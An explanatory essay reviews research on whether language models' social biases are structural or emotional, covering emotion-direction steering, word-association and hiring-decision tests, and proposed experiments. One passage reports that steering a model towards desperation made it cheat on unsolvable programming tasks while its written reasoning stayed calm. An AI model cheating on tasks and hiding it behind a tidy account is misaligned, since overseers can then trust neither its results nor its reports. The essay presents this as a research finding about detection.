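In October 2025, Abramski and colleagues called the biases of language models "largely structural". In April 2026, Abramski and colleagues reported that the structure of knowledge is consistently related to bias only in people, which can sound like the opposite.

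In the 2025 paper, a "structural" bias is one that consists only of links, while "structure" in the 2026 paper refers to the kind of knowledge that the links represent, such as associations or categories. Both statements could be true, because a model's bias might consist entirely of links in every layer and still change unpredictably from one layer to another.

But the later result doesn't support the earlier claim, because the study didn't measure valence or emotion, and its human networks also consist only of links. The lower bias in definitions and categories is therefore a structural difference in both senses. Abramski and colleagues' explanation, that these kinds of knowledge leave out stereotypical associations, doesn't involve feeling.

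In the conclusion of their 2025 paper, Abramski and colleagues describe the biases of models as "structurally similar" to those of people but different in content, polarity and intensity. Polarity is whether an association is positive or negative, so both sets of biases have an evaluative side, even though their evaluations differ. This further complicates the contrast between people and models.

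The maths anxiety study also makes it harder to treat "structural" and "affective" as opposites. Among the students, the best predictor of anxiety was a purely structural feature, the number of links to one word, while their ratings predicted little. If people's feelings can influence which words they link, finding that a bias consists of links doesn't rule out a feeling behind it.

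## Do models evaluate, and does it change how they judge people?

Word associations reveal little about what produces them. Researchers studying people have to look for the source indirectly, through heart rates, brain scans or drugs, but they can record a language model's internal activity, alter it and see whether the answers change. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found internal patterns for emotions that influence which activities the model chooses. There is much less evidence on whether such patterns affect how a model judges social groups.

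### Directions for emotions inside a model

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a long list of numbers, much as a word embedding represents a word. If those numbers tend to shift in the same way when a passage involves fear, that shift is a direction for fear.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted directions for 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences the emotion. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on these 1,200 stories, starting from the fiftieth token so that the emotion had time to appear. They then calculated

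direction for an emotion = average activity in its stories − average activity across all the emotions.

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the model's main patterns of activity on emotionally neutral text, because these sometimes distorted the measurements.

A direction found this way might respond only to words such as "panic". To check, the researchers gave the model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams. As the dose became dangerous, activity along the "afraid" direction rose and activity along the "calm" direction fell. The message contained no word for fear, so the directions seem to reflect what a text means.

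### Choices between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the directions are related to the model's preferences, meaning the options it picks. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping a fraudster cheat elderly people out of their savings. For each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, they asked the model which activity it would prefer and compared the probabilities it gave to the answers A and B. They used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted scored 2465, putting data into tables 1374 and helping with the fraud 583.

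They then measured how active each emotion direction was while the model read the name of an activity. To find out whether the directions also cause the preferences, they used steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal activity. They divided the activities into two halves and steered the model only while it processed the names of those in one half. These are the results for two of the directions:

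| Direction | Correlation with an activity's rating | Average change in rating after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Blissful | 0.71 | +212 |
| Hostile | −0.74 | −303 |

On the usual Elo scale,

probability of choosing an activity = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference in rating / 400)).

If two activities were evenly matched, raising one by 212 points would lead the model to choose it about 77% of the time. Lowering it by 303 points instead would lead the model to choose it about 15% of the time.

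The researchers repeated the steering with 35 emotions. Each emotion's effect closely matched its original correlation with the ratings (r = 0.85), so steering with emotions that were more active for popular activities tended to make activities more popular.

This is strong evidence that the model has an internal form of good and bad that affects what it chooses. The model answered with only a letter, so steering can't have worked simply by filling the reply with emotional words. But the researchers steered only on the names of the activities, so they may have changed how the model represented each activity more than they changed anything like its mood. For example, adding the "hostile" direction may have made the model process "format data into tables" as a nastier activity than it is.

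### Functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person feeling an emotion and that depend on an internal representation of that emotion. They stress that the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything, and that the mechanism may be quite different from the one in a human brain.

They also found no emotional state of the assistant that persists in the model's activity. The directions mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the text at that moment, even if it belongs to someone other than the assistant. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the "afraid" direction follows the character. The model can still keep track of the assistant's emotion by referring back to earlier tokens, but this differs from a human mood, which can last for hours and influence unrelated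 tasks.

These states can be hard to detect from the text alone. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that adding the "desperate" direction made the model cheat more often on programming tasks it could not solve honestly. In some cases, its written reasoning still looked calm and methodical. So a model's calm explanation of why a job applicant is unsuitable would be poor evidence that no such state influenced the decision.

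None of this shows a bias against a social group. A model could have working representations of hostility and bliss and apply them evenly to everyone. To test for an evaluative bias with this method, researchers would need to replace the activities with people who differ only in social group. They could then measure whether the "hostile" direction is more active for some groups, and whether that activity predicts worse treatment.

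### Word associations and decisions about people

Most research on how models treat groups examines only their answers. In direct tests, even fairly old assistants can seem almost unbiased. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, it said yes 89% of the time for white people and 91% for black people. It also chose "not enough info" for 98% of questions that lacked the information needed to answer them.

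Their indirect test, in which a model assigns words to one of two names or groups, gave very different results. The score is

bias = share of the first name's words that fit its stereotype + share of the second name's words that fit its stereotype − 1.

Suppose a model assigns six home words and two office words to Julia, and one home word and five office words to Ben. The score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or about 0.58. The maximum is 1, zero means no bias, and a negative score means the bias is the opposite of the stereotype.

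The test included both stereotypes and evaluations, and it helps to separate them. These are averages for eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus:

| What the model had to assign | Kind of task | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad words to "light" or "dark" | Evaluative | 0.78 |
| Good and bad words to "white" or "black" | Evaluative | 0.71 |
| Good and bad words to "abled" or "disabled" | Evaluative | 0.63 |
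| Good and bad words to "young" or "old" | Evaluative | 0.42 |
| Good and bad words to typical white or black surnames | Evaluative | −0.03 |
| Good and bad words to "straight" or "gay" | Evaluative | −0.12 |
| Harmless objects and weapons to "white" or "black" | Stereotype | 0.49 |
| Career and family words to men or women | Stereotype | 0.36 |
| Science and humanities words to men or women | Stereotype | 0.30 |

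If the models had only stereotypes, the scores on the evaluative tasks should be close to zero. Several are higher than the scores for gender stereotypes.

The two highest scores are weaker evidence than they look. The prompts for skin tone asked only for "light" or "dark", without mentioning skin or people. English speakers have long called sad and frightening things dark, so a model that pairs "tragic" with "dark" may be reproducing a metaphor. "Black" has some of the same problem. The racial difference vanished when the prompts used surnames, which avoid this problem, but surnames such as Johnson and Miller are weak clues to race. GPT-4 scored 0.32 on the surname task in a pilot study and almost exactly zero in the larger one a few months later. The results for disability and age are better evidence of negative associations with people, although "old" also describes things.

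#### From associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues also tested decisions. A model wrote short profiles of two people, then recommended one for each of two roles. In the larger study, the two people were job applicants, one with an English accent and the other with an African accent. On average, the models recommended the applicant with the African accent for the lower-status job 72% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias.

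That puts one group at a disadvantage, but it does not show why. A model might associate Africans with certain jobs without otherwise judging them as worse, or it might judge them as less capable in general. Other decisions in the study were really association tasks presented as decisions. In one, a black preschooler and a white preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model decides which child should draw something like "painful" and which should draw "joyful".

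An analysis of 617 prompts to GPT-4 linked the two tests. The estimated relationship was

log odds of a biased decision = 0.457 + 0.986 × association bias.

The probability of a biased decision therefore rises from about 61% when the association score is zero to 81% when it is one. But GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, so the word list it had already written may have directly influenced its decision. The link may be weaker when a model assesses someone without doing an association task first.

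Bai and colleagues then removed the comparison by having GPT-4 write one profile and answer yes or no to a proposed assignment:

| Person described | Said yes to a favourable assignment | Said yes to an unfavourable assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a marginalised group | 97% | 85% |
| Other person | 93% | 59% |

GPT-4 did not give marginalised people fewer favourable assignments, although a model that simply rated them lower should have done so. It was, however, much more reluctant to give unfavourable assignments to other people than to marginalised people. This unequal treatment looks less like a low opinion of marginalised people than a readiness to accept bad outcomes for them. A single favourability score would miss that difference.

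### In-groups and nationalities

A general preference should also appear where no particular stereotype applies. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) tested for one by having models complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are", which don't name any group. The models' sentences about "us" tended to be more positive and those about "them" more negative, as they often are in human writing. The study also found that the strength of the bias depended on a model's training text, and it looked for the same pattern in two large collections of real chatbot conversations.

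This bias would not appear in a list of links between named groups and traits, which is evidence that such a list would not describe all of a model's biases. But "we" in these sentences refers to an imagined writer's group, and a model can learn that writers tend to praise their own side without having a side itself. To show that the model takes sides, researchers would have to assign it to a group and then have it divide money between that group and another, or assess applications from both.

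Nationality allows a more direct test, because a model can choose between outcomes for people in different countries. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) used many such choices to calculate how much models value each outcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This would be an evaluative bias, because it concerns how much people's lives count rather than what those people are like.

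The exchange rate sounds more extreme than the underlying preference may be. Suppose the value of saving people from a country is

value = c + b × log₁₀(number of people),

where c depends on the country and b measures how much the number matters. If c is 0.1 higher for Japan and b is 1, one Japanese life is worth about 1.26 American lives. If b is only 0.1, the same small preference gives an exchange rate of ten to one. A model that pays little attention to numbers can therefore appear to value some lives at a tiny fraction of others. Making it pick one of two outcomes can also turn near-indifference into a ranking, so a good follow-up would let it answer that both are equally good.

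### Testing a bias by changing the mood

Unequal treatment is evidence of a disposition, but it doesn't show that the disposition is affective. A change of mood can help to test whether it is, by the same reasoning as in the propranolol experiments with people. A bias that depends on an emotional response should change when the response does.

The relevant quantity is the gap between groups. An angry judge may be harsher to everybody, and that would not be a sign of prejudice. Here is an example with invented ratings of equally qualified applicants:

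| Condition | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Anger, general harshness | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Anger, greater bias | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

The effect of anger on the bias is

shift = gap under anger − gap in the neutral condition.

It is zero in the second row and 0.6 in the third, even though group A's average rating fell by two points in both.

A shift would not prove that the bias is affective. People in a bad mood remember unpleasant things more easily, so the mood might only make them recall negative associations they already had. The absence of a shift would not rule out an evaluative bias either, because a settled low opinion of a group may not depend on mood. The test is most useful for separating biases that need an emotional state from those that don't.

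### Anxious prompts and emotional narrators

The simplest way to induce a mood in a model is to put emotional text in the prompt. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) did this with 40 anxiety-inducing texts. After reading one, the model answered ambiguous questions that allowed a stereotyped answer and filled in an anxiety questionnaire designed for people. The more anxious its questionnaire answers were after a text, the more often it chose the stereotyped answer. Fear and anxiety have also increased stereotyping in experiments on people.

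The experiment was early, and the models it used are now long out of date. Its measure also can't separate greater bias from worse performance. If the sensible answer to an ambiguous question is that nobody can tell, anything that distracts a model, even a long text on an unrelated topic, could produce more biased answers.

In Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, the emotion belongs to the person whose behaviour the model judges. They took 4,678 descriptions of morally disputed behaviour from an online forum and added an emotion to each, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable the behaviour was from 1 to 7. Four people also rated 100 of the situations. The table gives average changes from the version without emotion for four of the models and for people:

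| Respondent | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| People | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the systematic shifts found in models. But their evidence about people is weak because it comes from only four participants, whose average changes for negative emotions ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. The models also differed greatly. GPT-5.1 reacted about as weakly as people did, and GPT-OSS-20B, like the people, gave slightly higher ratings when the emotion was negative. Smaller models generally reacted most strongly.

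The study provides little evidence about mood in either case. Joy and remorse here are the narrator's emotions, and someone can use them as evidence without sharing them, as when a judge gives a remorseful offender a shorter sentence. Remorse made the models' judgements more lenient despite being unpleasant, probably because it suggests that the person knows they did wrong. The study also didn't compare social groups.

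### Is it an emotion or only likelier words?

A simpler explanation for the effects of emotional prompts is that the model could be predicting how an upset writer would go on, without having any internal state that functions like being upset. In the training text, angry passages tend to be followed by more anger, and frightened ones by suspicion, so a prompt that contains such a passage makes a harsh or stereotyped answer more likely.

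Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found signs of a related problem in *Sparks of Rationality*. They induced emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it choose between a certain sum and a gamble. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it never gambled, whatever the odds. Its written reasoning stayed neutral. The model treated the emotion as an instruction and concluded that it should avoid gambles because the user wanted it to show fear. When the researchers instead steered its internal activity towards fear, it became more cautious but still took better gambles more often than worse ones, a pattern similar to that seen in people.

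Emotional appeals can also work as persuasion. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested models on ambiguous questions about groups, adding pressure first towards one group and then towards the other. For unflattering questions about age, models picked the older person 57% of the time without pressure, 68% when pushed towards that answer and 45% when pushed away from it. Emotional appeals were among the most effective kinds of pressure. An induced mood should move a bias in a direction that depends on the emotion. If an appeal can instead move the bias towards whichever group it favours, the model is responding to the argument.

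Everything a language model does changes which words are likely, and a functional emotion would work the same way. Showing that the probabilities changed therefore can't distinguish a functional emotion from the simpler explanation. Evidence for a functional emotion would be a change that general negativity can't explain, such as a wider gap in how the model judges equally qualified people. The change would also have to appear when neither the prompt nor the answer contains emotional language.

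### Steering emotions and measuring bias

Steering removes the emotional text. In Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, the researchers used it to measure how emotions affect bias, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They found directions for emotions with the help of labelled examples and added them to the activity for every token:

new activity = old activity + β × direction / length of the direction.

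The number β sets the strength. They then gave the steered model standard tests, including tests of stereotyping and unequal preferences.

In people, anger can increase automatic prejudice against outsiders, so it was expected to do the same in the model. But anger had little effect on the measures of bias, although it made the model's language more toxic. Joy made the model more biased. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model's biases come from something like hostility.

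Joy may have worked by making the model more agreeable. A joyful Llama also corrected fewer false statements in questions and refused fewer harmful requests. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered the model towards the personality trait of agreeableness, it agreed with stereotypes more often too. A model that agrees with everything will look prejudiced on a bias test that measures agreement with statements about groups. An experiment in which the model rates individual people numerically would avoid this problem.

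Tak and colleagues instead measured how much Qwen3-4B relied on a cue about a person's category or role. They gave the model short cases with evidence balanced on both sides and added a single cue that favoured one verdict. Psychologists have found that anger makes people rely more on such cues and that sadness makes them examine the evidence more carefully. Neither emotion reliably changed the model's reliance on the cue, whether the researchers induced the emotion with a prompt or by steering.

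The steering did affect other judgements. Steering towards anger made the model punish more severely in legal cases, as anger does in people. It also made the model more generous in a task about welfare payments, whereas angry people give less. A general failure of the method therefore probably doesn't explain why steering had no effect on stereotyping. Tak and colleagues suggest that the model's written reasoning may explain it. Anger increases stereotyping in people partly by discouraging careful thought, but the model reasoned at length in every condition. It would be worth repeating the test with the reasoning switched off.

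### An experiment with matched groups

Each experiment so far contains part of a good test. Sofroniew and colleagues had well-checked emotion directions but studied activities rather than people. The two studies by Banayeeanzade, Tak and their colleagues measured bias under steering, but did not measure the gap between ratings of people who differ only in their group. Steering with well-checked emotion directions and measuring this gap would be a more direct test of whether the biases are affective than any comparison of word associations.

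Researchers could start with several hundred job applications and make two copies of each, identical except for a name or another sign of group membership. The model would rate every copy separately from 1 to 10, in a neutral condition and while steered towards anger, fear, disgust, sadness, calm and joy. The main result would be the shift in the gap for each emotion. If σ is the standard deviation of the shift across applications and δ is the smallest average shift worth detecting, the experiment needs roughly

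(2.8 × σ / δ)²

applications for an 80% chance of finding it. With σ at 1 point and δ at 0.1, that is about 780, which is easy to do with a model and very hard with human participants.

The ratings should be numbers, because emotion directions can change the probability of words that name groups. Sofroniew and colleagues report that "Gay" is among the words that the "angry" direction suppresses most. If a model had to answer by naming the gay or the straight applicant, steering towards anger could change its answer without changing how it assessed them.

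#### Where and how strongly to steer

Steering only on the applicant's name would copy the experiment with activities. It would test whether attaching hostility to a person lowers their rating. It probably does, but that wouldn't show whether the model attaches more hostility to some groups in the first place. To find that out, researchers should run the model without steering and compare how active the "hostile" direction is on the two versions of each application. Steering on everything except the name and other signs of group membership would be closer to inducing a mood, since the emotion would then have no special connection with the applicant.

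The strength of the added emotion direction also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding one direction at a strength of 3 made the model report the intended emotion 86% of the time and only slightly reduced the coherence of its text, from 4.7 out of 5 to 4.6. At a strength of 5, it reported the intended emotion 99% of the time, but coherence fell to 3.9. A less coherent model may rely more on stereotypes simply because it uses less of the application, so the weaker setting would be safer. Researchers should also test random directions of the same length. If those widen the gap as much as anger does, the cause is disruption rather than emotion.

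Asking the model how it feels is a reasonable way to check the steering, but not just before it rates someone, because its answer would then be part of the text it bases the rating on. *Outraged AI* (2025), a study of whether models and people punish unfair behaviour at a cost to themselves, compared decisions made with and without a report of emotion. A similar precaution here would be to collect the reports in separate conversations.

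#### Changing the group from inside

Names are an imperfect signal of race or gender, as the weak results for surnames suggest. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) instead leaves the text unchanged and steers the model along directions for race or gender while it makes a decision. It uses eleven steering strengths, from −1 to 1, to trace how the decision changes as the strength increases. Adding a direction for anger at the same time would test whether anger makes the model more sensitive to race or gender.

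The group directions need checking first. The study derived its race direction from sentences in African American and mainstream white American English, so that direction may partly represent dialect or informality. It derived its gender direction from sentences ChatGPT wrote to reflect common stereotypes, so steering along it could make an applicant seem gentler as well as more feminine. A lower rating for a management job might then come from the gentleness. Researchers could build cleaner directions from pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "she" or "he", and compare the results with those from names.
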